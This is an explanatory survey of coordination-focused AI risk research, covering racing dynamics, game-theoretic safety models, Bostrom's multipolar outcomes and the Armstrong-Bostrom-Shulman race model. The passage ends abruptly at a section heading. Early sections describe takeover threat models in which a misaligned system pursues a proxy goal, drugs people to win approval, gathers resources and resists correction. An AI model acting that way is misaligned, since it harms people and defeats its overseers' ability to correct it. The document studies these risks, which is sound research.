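# Coordination-centered thinking about AI risk, 2014 to 2025: from multipolar outcomes to gradual disempowerment

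## Two reasons to expect AI to go badly, and the terms used to state them

Some researchers think advanced artificial intelligence could cause an existential catastrophe, either by killing everyone or by permanently leaving people with no real say over their future. They disagree about what would bring this about. Technical pessimists expect catastrophe mainly because aligning advanced AI, or getting it to do what people want, is too hard. Structural pessimists expect it mainly because competition and weak institutions will lead companies and governments to a result that few of them want, which they think could happen even if AI systems follow instructions perfectly. The labels are shorthand for lines of argument, and many people accept both.

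### One scenario for each view

An AI system's alignment is the degree to which it does what the people it acts for want. This definition leaves out morality, so a system that faithfully helps a fraudster is aligned with the fraudster. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) also applies the word to economies, states and cultures, meaning the degree to which they produce what people want. An AI system can be well aligned while the economy around it is poorly aligned, so it helps to specify which system is meant each time.

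The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky and two colleagues founded in 2000, makes the bluntest technical case for pessimism. Instead of writing a modern AI system rule by rule, engineers run a training procedure that adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, and they understand little of what those numbers do. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) argues that this procedure shapes behavior without fixing the aims behind it, so the system ends up pursuing a stand-in for its makers' goal, much as humans, whom natural selection shaped to pass on their genes, ended up liking sugar and fat. The stand-in and the real goal agree during training but diverge once the system has options it never had there. In one example from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, which AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) condenses,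 a system trained to win people's approval later finds it can do best by drugging them into expressing happiness.

In this scenario, a system far smarter than its makers would gather resources and resist correction, because resources and freedom from interference help with almost any goal. It might build machinery that copies itself, and the waste and heat from its engineering projects could make the planet uninhabitable within months. MIRI holds that the outcome would be the same whether the system belonged to a private company or an army, a democracy or a dictatorship. Its research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 percent unless governments intervene soon.

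For the structural view, suppose twenty freight companies each rely on an AI system that does exactly what management asks. One company finds that the employees who check the system's decisions are slowing it down, and lets them go. It now quotes faster and at lower prices than its rivals, who must do the same or close. Their suppliers and banks face the same choice. As wages shrink across the economy, people have less to spend, until companies earn more by serving one another than by serving people. Governments funded by taxes on automated companies have less reason to listen to citizens. All of this happens without any AI system disobeying anyone. The example illustrates the mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which those who resist the pressure to replace people lose out to those who give in.

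Many of the managers in that story might have signed a pact to keep people in charge, had the pact bound their competitors as well. That makes the outcome a coordination failure, a bad result that the parties would have avoided had they been able to make and enforce an agreement. (Game theorists often use the phrase more narrowly, for players stuck in the worse of two stable outcomes.)

Either view allows for a fast or a slow catastrophe. Misaligned systems could gain control over decades, and rival states with perfectly obedient weapons could ruin the world within hours. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the slow scenarios, instead separates the views roughly by speed, contrasting a sudden machine takeover with a slow decline.

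### Which outcomes each view fears

Crossing the two problems gives four possible worlds.

| | Coordination achieved | Coordination not achieved |
|---|---|---|
| **Alignment of AI systems solved** | Neither view fears this world | Structural pessimists fear it: obedient systems serve rivals who cannot stop competing |
| **Alignment of AI systems not solved** | Technical pessimists fear it, if the united powers build advanced AI anyway | Both fear it |

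Coordination can prevent disaster even if alignment remains unsolved, provided the parties agree not to build superintelligence. MIRI argues that a single global project that built a superintelligence with today's methods would kill everyone just as surely as a race would, and it calls for a global agreement not to build one.

Most of the dispute concerns a world with alignment but without coordination. *Against racing to AGI* (2025; AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities) argues directly that this world is dangerous, because a technical solution to alignment removes only one of several routes to catastrophe, even if every leading developer adopts it. The forum post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* concludes, more hesitantly, that a handful of superintelligent systems controlled by a few governments could probably coexist for a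 while, but not indefinitely, unless the systems themselves devised ways of coordinating that no human has yet thought of.

The table makes the two problems look more independent than they are. Even once someone knows how to align an AI system, getting every developer to put in the resources to do it takes coordination. Rushing also leaves developers less time to work out how to align AI.

### Why firms that prefer safety may still skip it

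Structural pessimists borrow most of their vocabulary from economics. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the transaction. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) gives the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens over a possible brake fault. A failure would have endangered the owners, who could stop buying Volkswagens, and pedestrians, who were not customers. Companies tend to spend too little on preventing harm to people who aren't their customers because they bear less of the cost.

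Externalities explain why companies neglect outsiders. Companies can also act against their own shared interest, as an example with invented numbers shows. Firms A and B are about to release competing AI products, and each can test its product first or skip testing.

- Buyers will spend $10 million in all. Firms that release together take $5 million each. A firm that skips while its rival tests arrives first and takes $9 million, leaving $1 million.
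- Testing costs a firm $1 million.
- Each untested product carries a risk of an accident that would discredit the whole industry, at an expected cost of $2 million to each firm.

Adding these up gives the payoffs below, in millions of dollars, with firm A's first.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 4, 4 | −2, 7 |
| **A skips** | 7, −2 | 1, 1 |

If B tests, A earns 7 by skipping and 4 by testing. If B skips, A earns 1 by skipping and loses 2 by testing. Either way, skipping raises A's payoff by 3 and lowers B's by 6. B faces the same payoffs, so both skip and earn 1 each, though they would have earned 4 each if both had tested. The table does not include the harm to users and bystanders.

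Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma, after a story in which a prosecutor tempts two suspects to confess against each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines it only by the order of the payoffs. A player gets the most by cheating while the other cooperates, less if both cooperate, less again if both cheat, and the least by cooperating while the other cheats. Here those payoffs are 7, 4, 1 and −2.

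The outcome in which both firms skip testing is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. A firm that starts testing while its rival still skips sees its payoff fall from 1 to −2. Mutual testing is not an equilibrium, because either firm could raise its payoff from 4 to 7 by defecting. An equilibrium can be a bad outcome, and the parties' separate decisions will not correct it.

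Even complete confidence that B will test gives A no reason to test. Askell and colleagues compare the expected payoffs of the two choices. If A thinks B will test with probability *p*, testing earns A 4*p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 6*p* − 2, in millions of dollars, and skipping earns 7*p* + (1 − *p*), or 6*p* + 1. Skipping therefore earns $3 million more whatever the value of *p*. A fine of more than $3 million for skipping would make testing the better choice.

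If there is no fine but customers punish a firm that skips while its rival tests, so that the lone skipper earns 3 rather than 7, testing becomes the better choice whenever *p* is above three quarters. The game then has two equilibria, both firms testing or both skipping, and which one they reach depends on what each expects of the other. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Askell and colleagues point out that a stag hunt is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma, and that repeated dealings can turn a prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt, because firms that meet again can reward and retaliate. Single-shot examples like the testing dilemma therefore tend to be too pessimistic.

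A collective action problem is the general case, in which any number of parties would all be better off if they all cooperated, but each believes that defecting is in its own interest. Outsiders can benefit from such a problem. A price war hurts sellers but helps their customers, and antitrust law exists partly to stop sellers from agreeing to end it. The cases that matter for AI risk are those in which the parties and the public both lose.

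A race to the bottom on safety is a collective action problem. One company cuts back on safety work to move faster, which worsens its rivals' expected positions in the race, so they cut back too. The companies end up in roughly the same positions they would have held anyway, but with riskier products. In the extreme case, safety spending falls until winning is barely worth the effort.

Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they do not generally cut corners to do so. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and customers' caution have raised the "bottom" to a tolerable level. They also concede that their analysis assumes at least a moderate advantage for whoever comes first. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and the pressure to cut corners weakens when these benefits outweigh those of being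 early.

### Cause or amplifier

Nearly everyone who writes about AI risk agrees that competition makes things worse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts risks by cause into misuse, misalignment and systemic risk, and lists race dynamics and collective action problems separately, as amplifiers of all three. Yet its systemic category already covers harms, such as the concentration of power, that don't require any single AI system to behave badly. AI Impacts, a research project that catalogs arguments about AI risk, lists destructive competition as a separate argument. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) names competitive pressure as a second concern, less explored than the alignment problem.

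Work beginning around 2014 supports the stronger claim that coordination failure can cause a catastrophe in its own right. One can test this claim by assuming that every AI system does what its owner wants, then asking whether disaster still follows and whether an enforceable agreement would have prevented it. If the disaster requires some system to misbehave, competition only amplifies the risk from misalignment.

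Many people think both causes are real. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* gives some evidence of this. It asked 135 researchers to assume that AI had led to an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among five scenarios and "other," and 75 responded. The median respondent gave a combined 50 percent to the three scenarios about misaligned systems. Much of the rest went to war, misuse and "other."

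Respondents disagreed sharply but did not split into camps. If they had formed six equal groups, each certain of a different answer, their average distance from the mean would have been about 28 percentage points. The actual distance was between 9 and 18 points. The evidence is rough because the scenarios overlap and none isolates coordination failure. The closest is war, which the *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* defined as a conflict between humans that developments in AI make worse.

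The main works on coordination as a cause of catastrophe, with one forerunner from 2013, are these:

- 2013 and 2016: Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model rival teams that skimp on safety to finish first; a journal version follows in 2016.
- 2014: The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence*, considers a multipolar outcome, a world after advanced AI in which several powers compete and none is supreme.
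- 2018 and 2019: Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, asks whether some technologies would devastate any civilization without much stronger policing and global governance.
- 2019: Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, add structural risk to the familiar pair of accidents and misuse.
- 2019: The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in *What Failure Looks Like*, describes a gradual loss of human influence to systems that pursue easily measured goals.
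- 2020: Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish a technical research agenda on existential safety that covers many people and many AI systems at once.
- 2021: Critch describes robust agent-agnostic processes, which continue whichever particular agents carry out their parts.
- 2023: Dan Hendrycks argues that natural selection will favor selfish AI systems, and with two colleagues lists an AI race among four sources of catastrophic risk.
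- 2025: Kulveit and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over economy, culture and state without a sudden takeover.

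## Multipolar outcomes in Bostrom's Superintelligence

If machines far smarter than people arrive, one power may end up in charge of the world, or several may go on competing. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) finds reason to worry in both cases. The outcome under a single power depends on what that power wants. If there are several, it also depends heavily on how they interact, and competition could lead to a result that none of them would choose. By 2014, he had been writing for more than a decade about the harm competition can do.

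### Whimpers and singletons

In a 2002 paper classifying existential risks, Bostrom used "whimper" for an outcome in which a civilization reaches great technological power and then gradually and irrevocably loses nearly everything people value. Evolution could cause this, since a trait that people prize can disappear if it does not help its bearers compete. *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) argued that competition could keep producing complex and intelligent organization while eliminating every kind of being that people care about. It added that under some conditions only a worldwide policy that changed which traits succeed could prevent this.

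Such a policy needs someone with the power to enforce it. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or an unchallengeable AI would qualify. Even a moral code could count, if its followers favored one another so reliably that everyone else found it worthwhile to join.

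Any form of singleton could solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, a wasteful rush to colonize space, or an evolutionary drift toward something terrible. The drawback is that a failure would harm the whole world, and there would be no neighboring countries for people to move to or for the singleton to learn from. Bostrom nonetheless thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton.

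### How the speed of takeoff sets the number of powers

The 2014 book introduces the term "decisive strategic advantage," a lead in technology and other resources big enough for complete world domination. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that the idea is relative, since a technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

A project with a decisive strategic advantage might not use it to form a singleton. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 but did not form one. In 1946 it proposed to put nuclear technology under an international agency, but Stalin refused because he saw that other countries could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies. Bostrom thinks human groups hold back partly because they dislike big gambles, conspirators fear one another, and conquest is costly. He thinks these restraints would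 be much weaker for a superintelligent AI with one set of goals and no internal factions.

In the book, the rival powers in a multipolar outcome are superintelligent agencies. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to the book, defines a multipolar outcome more loosely as any situation in which no single agent takes over the world. That definition would also cover the present.

The outcome depends largely on the speed of the takeoff, the passage from human-level to strongly superhuman machine intelligence. If it takes hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the next one starts. If it takes many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, with none far enough ahead to dominate. At speeds in between, either could happen. Bostrom looks at six twentieth-century technologies that the superpowers thought strategically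 important, including the fission bomb and the satellite launcher. The second country trailed the first by one to 60 months, which is longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one.

A modest lead can also grow during the takeoff. Suppose the takeoff lasts a year, with nine months before the "crossover," the point at which the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and three months after it. If the leader starts six months early, it reaches superintelligence while its rival is still three months short of the crossover.

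A simple equation in the book shows why the last stretch could be so quick. Let *I* be the system's capability and *c* the constant effort that people put into improving it. If improvement gets easier in proportion to capability, then before the system can help, its growth rate is *cI*, and Bostrom sets *c* so that capability doubles every 18 months. From the crossover on, the system adds its own effort:

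d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*)*I*

The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capability has grown a thousandfold just before month 18. If a rival follows the same curve six months behind, the leader is about 26 percent ahead before the crossover. When the leader has grown a thousandfold, the rival has grown less than fourfold, so the leader is roughly 260 times as capable. The curve is only an illustration, and real growth would slow as machines neared physical limits. The curve also leaves out copying. A rival that can steal or imitate the leader's work will not stay six months behind.

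A single dominant power gets so much attention in the book because Bostrom expected a fast or medium takeoff, though he did not rule out a slow one. Critics dispute both the forecast and the inference. Hanson, an economist whose work Bostrom draws on, doubts that one project could outgrow the rest of the world, because he expects progress to come from many small innovations by many firms. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that even a slow takeoff can give one party a decisive advantage.

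### An economy of digital minds

Bostrom assumes a lightly regulated economy, secure property rights and a moderately rapid arrival of cheap digital minds as a starting point for examining how several powers would affect one another. Some of these minds could be emulations, which are software copies of particular human brains, and others could be AI systems built from scratch.

If digital workers did almost every job better than people and cost less, owners could copy them to make more. Pay would then fall toward the cost of running one more machine, far below what a person needs to live. Machines have mostly raised wages in the past because they made workers more productive. Carriages and ploughs also made horses more useful, until cars and tractors replaced them. By Bostrom's figures, the United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and 2 million by the early 1950s.

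The number of horses in the United States has since recovered to just under 10 million, mainly because richer Americans took up riding. People might likewise pay extra for human athletes or handmade goods. Writers who fear misaligned AI use the comparison with horses differently. On the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?* argues that horses survived because they stayed useful or because some people cared about them. It argues that people could not stay useful to a superintelligence, so their survival would depend on whether it cared about them.

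In Bostrom's version, people have another way to avoid poverty, because they own capital and can vote. Historically, about 30 percent of world income has gone to owners of capital and 70 percent to workers. If machines do all the work, nearly all income goes to owners. As an invented example, if world income rose from 100 to 10,000, wages would fall from 70 to almost nothing, while income from capital would rise from 30 to nearly 10,000. Anyone with a little stock or a partly funded pension would be rich. Many people have neither, and in Denmark and Sweden 30 percent of the population report debts larger than their assets. But governments could tax the new wealth, and Bostrom thinks a single country could then support everyone on Earth with the share of its income that many countries now spend on foreign aid.

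Population growth threatens this prosperity. Average income rises in the long run only if the economy grows faster than the population (Bostrom 2009), a principle associated with Thomas Malthus. The economy has grown faster since the Industrial Revolution, but digital minds could change that, because software can double its numbers in minutes. If growth sped up again as much as it did with farming and with industry, Hanson's historical data would imply an economy that doubled every two weeks. If the digital population doubled every day, then after ten days it would be 1,024 times larger and the economy about 1.6 times larger, so income per head would have fallen by a factor of more than 600.

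If property were secure, groups that saved and limited their numbers could stay rich, while those that multiplied would sink to subsistence. Redistributing wealth from savers to the fast-growing groups would spread the poverty. Human savers could still fall behind machines, because a rich investor with skill can earn more than one without it. People with perfectly loyal machine advisers would keep pace. Without such advisers, the machines' share of the economy would approach 100 percent, although the shrinking human share could still buy more each year if the economy grew fast and the law protected human wealth. Bostrom doubts that the law would always protect it. In his bleakest scenario, people cut their expenses until they are barely conscious brains in vats, saving up to pay for a clone.

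### What competition might remove

The digital workers would vastly outnumber people, so their lives could matter most. Owners would favor those who worked willingly for their upkeep and handed back anything extra, so it would matter little whether they were legally slaves or employees. It might also be cheaper to delete a tired emulation each evening and start a rested copy in the morning.

Whether such a life would be pleasant depends on which mood makes the workers most productive. They could enjoy themselves in virtual palaces if that mood is joyful eagerness, or suffer through every waking hour if it is anxious fixation. Bostrom does not claim to know which mood that would be, and he warns against guessing from how people would feel in the workers' place, since owners could adjust the workers' feelings directly.

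Emulated minds might also hand over their functions to specialist modules, starting with arithmetic, then choosing words and eventually running their lives. An emulation that insisted on doing these things itself would be like a person who grows vegetables as a hobby, and if resources flowed to the efficient, it would lose out in the end. Carried far enough, this would leave an advanced economy in which nothing is conscious, which Bostrom calls "a Disneyland without children."

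Music, jokes and play have survived natural selection so far, but Bostrom argues that they may have done so for reasons that would no longer apply among digital minds. Play teaches young animals skills, but one program can copy another's skills. Music and humor may have evolved as signals of health or status that are hard to fake, like a peacock's tail, but a digital mind could prove its qualities more easily by letting an auditor inspect its code. Even if hard-to-fake displays continued, they might not be worth having.

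The argument supports a warning more than a prediction. It depends on modules working well separately, and Bostrom admits that reasoning, language and planning might work best when combined in something like a human mind, in which case outsourcing would stop early. Whether competition must eliminate such values became a separate dispute after Hendrycks took up the evolutionary argument in 2023.

### Hanson's more cheerful forecast

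Hanson accepts much of Bostrom's economics but reaches a friendlier conclusion. *The Age of Em* (2016) is his detailed forecast of a society run by emulations, or "ems." Wages are close to subsistence, most ems are copies of a small number of unusually productive people, and the economy doubles every month or so. Biological humans no longer have jobs, but those who own assets live comfortably on them, much as retirees do today.

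The ems work long hours, but cheap virtual surroundings spare them hunger and disease, and competition favors those who like their jobs. Hanson offers the book as a forecast, not a recommendation, but he thinks most ems would find their lives worth living. He points out that our ancestors would have disliked much about modern life, so a modern reader's distaste for the em world is weak evidence that it would be bad.

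Hanson and Bostrom mostly agree about wages, but differ over how much poverty matters and how long human-like workers would last. Hanson stresses that poor people throughout history have generally valued their lives. Bostrom expects the emulation era to be brief, because emulations would soon design AI systems that outperform them. Hanson's reassurance also assumes that the workers have human minds, so it applies poorly to the AI systems that companies now build, which learn from human writing and are not copies of anyone's brain.

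Bostrom cites Hanson's 1998 model of space colonization, which predicts that without a singleton, rival colonists would burn up the resources they were racing to claim.

### Why several powers might become one

Bostrom argues that a multipolar world could still end in a singleton. A second technological leap, perhaps from emulations to better AI, could give one power a decisive advantage. Powers could also grow by unifying internally. Carl Shulman, whom Bostrom cites, suggested that groups of emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for their group would outcompete organizations of self-interested members. A government staffed by copies of one trusted official could police a whole population.

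The powers might also agree to unite, since they would gain a lot by avoiding wars and limiting population growth. Treaties often fail because the parties can't detect cheating, can't punish it or can't agree on how to divide the gains. Advanced AI might make trustworthy enforcers possible, if the parties could jointly design an agency they all trusted. But an agency strong enough to overrule every great power on matters of security would be a singleton.

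Bargaining could get harder if an AI system could irrevocably commit to rejecting any deal that gave it less than 99 percent of the gains, because its partners would have to choose between 1 percent and nothing. If several parties made such commitments, there would be no deal, and perhaps a war. Victory for one side would again produce a singleton, and a stalemate could waste much of the future.

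### The race and the case for collaboration

Competition could do harm before anyone builds a superintelligence. Bostrom says a race dynamic exists when one project fears that another will overtake it, even if the fear is mistaken. The Allies hurried to build the atomic bomb partly because they wrongly believed that Germany might be close. Racing puts pressure on projects to skimp on safety, which Bostrom explores with a simplified version of the model he made with Armstrong and Shulman. Projects would also be less willing to share ideas about safety. A lagging state might attack the leader, and a leader expecting this might attack first. Bostrom expects most of the harm to come from neglected precautions and much less from fighting.

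Collaboration would ease all of these problems, and Bostrom thinks it would probably also spread the gains more widely. Spreading them would be fairer, since a project that builds superintelligence endangers everyone, including people who never agreed to the risk. Self-interest is another argument for sharing, because the observable universe seems to contain more than one empty galaxy per person, and most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion. This argument won't persuade someone who wants to be the richest person alive, or a utilitarian who values a billion galaxies of happy lives a billion times as much as one.

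Bostrom proposes a "common good principle," under which developers should build superintelligence only to benefit all of humanity, guided by widely shared ethical ideals. Companies could adopt a "windfall clause," a promise to share with everyone any profits above some enormous threshold, such as a trillion dollars a year. The promise costs a company little while almost nobody expects profits that large. It is also easier to make before anyone knows who will win, because a clear leader has less to gain from sharing. Bostrom prefers an informal norm at first, partly because a joint research project could itself speed up AI.

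Collaboration before superintelligence is developed does not guarantee collaboration afterward. If takeoff is fast and nobody cooperates, the winner will probably form a singleton, which by definition solves coordination problems. Partners who keep pace with one another could instead remain separate powers. Bostrom answers that partners able to shape the outcome would let this happen only if they foresaw no catastrophe. But foresight alone isn't enough, because both firms in the testing dilemma described earlier can foresee the bad outcome and still end up there.

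### How far the book was structural

The multipolar chapter and the pages on collaboration take up about 35 of the book's 260 pages. Most of the rest concerns how to control one system. The book's central argument for doom is that the first superintelligence may gain a decisive advantage and could have almost any goal. The rest of the argument is much like MIRI's. Competition matters to it mainly because it makes developers careless, which increases the risk of misalignment. Bostrom says that if nobody solves the control problem, the amount of collaboration after the transition may hardly matter. Noema's *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says* quotes him as saying that a sane, globally organized humanity would postpone superintelligence until it could be built safely. Here too he wants coordination chiefly to allow time to solve the technical problem.

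The multipolar chapter describes a catastrophe that requires no misaligned system. Digital workers could do exactly what their owners wanted while competition eliminated conscious minds from the economy, an outcome that an enforceable agreement could have prevented. The book less clearly attributes human ruin to structural causes. Humans with loyal machines and secure property could keep up with the economy, so their ruin requires runaway population growth, poor saving, weak property rights or an unsolved control problem. Kulveit and colleagues returned to that economic argument in 2025 and gave more attention to how people could lose their influence over the state.

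## The racing-to-the-precipice model

A short game theory paper that Bostrom wrote with Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman supports his claim that a race puts pressure on projects to skimp on safety. Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, where they wrote it, issued it as a technical report in October 2013. *AI & Society* published it online in 2015 and in print in 2016, and economists and political scientists were still building on it in 2026. In the testing dilemma described earlier, a firm can only test or skip testing. The 2013 model lets teams choose any level of safety, so one can calculate how much safety they would give up and what would make them give up more.

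### Teams, scores and payoffs

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the other teams' precautions.

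Any increase in safety therefore reduces a team's speed by the same amount. A team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.6 scores 0.3. It loses to a team with capability 0.5 and safety 0.1, which scores 0.4 and then has a 90% chance of causing a disaster.

The number *µ* measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If *µ* is 0.1, the weakest possible team can overtake the strongest by giving up a tenth of its safety. If *µ* is 10, dropping all precautions will seldom change who wins.

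A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. The variable *e* is enmity, the amount a team loses when a rival succeeds instead. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If the winner has safety *s*, the probability that it avoids disaster, its expected payoff is *s* and each loser's is (1 − *e*)*s*, so winning is worth *es* more than losing.

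### How much safety the teams choose

The Nash equilibrium depends on what the teams know, and Armstrong and colleagues work through three cases.

In the no-information case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All teams face the same decision, so they choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*.

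Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, which is worth *ε* × *es*/*µ*. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of *ε*, which costs it *ε*/*n*. Teams go on cutting until the gain equals the cost:

*es*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *µ*/(*en*)

The risk of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*). If *µ* is at least *en*, teams take complete precautions and the risk is zero.

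**Private information.** Suppose each team knows its own capability *x* but not its rivals'. Stronger teams can afford to be more careful, and the strongest team still wins. The same balance of gain against cost gives a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. On average the strongest of *n* teams has a capability of *nµ*/(*n* + 1), so as long as *µ* is below *en* − *e* + 1, the risk is

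1 − *nµ*/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1))

In the public-information case, every team's capability is known and only the top two teams matter. Suppose the leader is ahead by *Δ* and chooses safety level *s*. The runner-up can overtake by setting its own safety just below *s* − *Δ*, for an expected payoff of about *s* − *Δ*. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. These payoffs are equal when *s* = *Δ*/*e*, which is the highest safety the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2. If the top two teams are level, the winner takes no precautions.

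The average lead is *µ*/(*n* + 1), so the risk is 1 − *µ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) when *µ* is below *e*. When *µ* is larger, the lead can exceed what complete safety requires, and the formula gains the term (*µ* − *e*)^(*n*+1)/(*e*(*n* + 1)*µ*^*n*).

### What the formulas give

With *µ* set to 1, the probability of disaster is as follows.

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
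|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

Nobody has measured *µ* or *e*, so these numbers are not forecasts, but they show that the race is a coordination failure. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and public information, the winner's safety averages 1/3 and each team wins half the time, so each can expect a payoff of 1/6. If an enforceable agreement made both take complete precautions, each could expect 1/2.

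In their abstract, Armstrong and colleagues state the model's best-known result, that danger increases the more teams know about their own and one another's capabilities. This does not always hold. In the last two rows of the table, public information is safer than private information, and the body of the 2013 report acknowledges this for cases where both *µ* and enmity are low. Under the formulas, having no information is never the most dangerous case, but whether private or public information is more dangerous varies.

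With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, a leader whose position is public can take complete precautions once it is 0.5 ahead, which happens a quarter of the time. A team that knows only its own capability would need a capability of 1.5 to do the same, which no team has when *µ* is 1. The gap in risk between private and public information is wider at an enmity of 0.1, where the risk is 0.39 under private information and 0.10 under public information.

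When skill matters more, the order reverses. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and *µ* at 3, the risk is 0.15 under private information and 0.30 under public information. Under private information, a team knows only its own capability and takes big risks only if it is weak. A weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, and this quickly becomes rare as *µ* grows. Under public information, the leader takes risks whenever the runner-up is close behind, and such small leads become rare more slowly.

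The other results are less surprising. Raising *µ* lowers the risk in all three cases, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research toward approaches in which cutting corners gains little. Lower enmity also makes the race safer, so they also suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Adding teams usually increases the risk. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a November 2026 working paper, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues report a related result, that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed.

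The rule that extra teams raise the risk has one exception. Under private information, if *µ* is 10 and enmity is 1, the risk falls from about 1.3 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five, because a larger field is less likely to produce a weak winner. Armstrong and colleagues doubt that this is much use in practice, since the members of a divided team would have to forget each other's capabilities.

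### What the model assumes

The race ends when one team builds its AI, and nobody else's AI matters afterward. The model therefore describes a race toward something like Bostrom's singleton and cannot describe a multipolar outcome. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this assumption by letting the loser's carelessness add to the danger. This raises the risk, because each side's precautions slow only that side but protect both.

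The model also assumes that a team can always achieve complete safety by giving up a known amount of speed. Every team knows exactly how safe it is, so no disaster in the model results from a team overestimating its own precautions. Technical pessimists reject these assumptions, since they think nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system safe, however much speed a team gives up.

This assumption affects how much the model supports structural pessimism. Disasters in the model come from an AI that goes wrong, so if safety precautions did not slow teams down, no disaster would occur however fiercely they competed. By the test set out earlier, competition amplifies the risk from faulty AI rather than creating a separate one. But competition is also the only reason anything goes wrong in the model, because a team without rivals would always choose complete safety.

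In the model, every team has the same enmity toward every other, and enmity never exceeds 1, so no team prefers a disaster to a rival's victory. Real rivals may differ widely. Emery-Xu and colleagues let states differ in how much they mind a disaster, and find that a careful state cuts its precautions when it races a careless one.

Teams also choose their safety level only once, so they cannot watch a rival, respond to its moves or build a reputation, and they cannot sign treaties. Armstrong and colleagues list several of these simplifications, and the abstract of the 2016 journal version makes its policy lessons conditional on the results holding up in more realistic models. Later work has tested this by dropping one or two assumptions at a time.

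### Adding luck

In the 2013 model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues make winning partly a matter of luck. Two states compete, and a state with a lead of *k* in the score wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*mk*)), where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning if *m* is 1, 65 percent if *m* is 6 and 99 percent if *m* is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 one.

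Less decisive races are usually safer, because a state gains little by cutting corners when the result depends largely on chance. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development and high near the end, when researchers know which steps remain.

Making capabilities public can reduce or increase the danger of a race. Two states may learn that they are far apart and compete less, or learn that they are nearly level and both cut safety sharply to win. In a highly decisive race between bitter rivals, the harm from close races outweighs the benefit, so public information is more dangerous than private information, as Armstrong and colleagues found. In a less decisive race, public information is safer. In one simulated case, with an enmity of 0.9 and *µ* at 1.44, the switch comes when decisiveness, *m*, is about 6.

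Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with historical cases. In 1957, Sputnik revealed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite within four months. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons program, and no race followed. Most countries that know they are far behind the nuclear powers have accepted a treaty that bars them from building bombs.

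The missile race shows that a side with a large lead can still rush if it doesn't know it is ahead. Soviet leaders boasted of a huge arsenal without proving it, and American planners, who believed they were far behind, built missiles quickly. In 1961 they learned that the Soviet Union had four missiles, while the United States had 40.

The four cases fit the model, but they are weak evidence for it because they were chosen to illustrate it. The missile case fits less well than it seems to, because much of that contest was over how many missiles each side built, while the model describes a race to be first with a new technology.

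### Letting the race unfold over time

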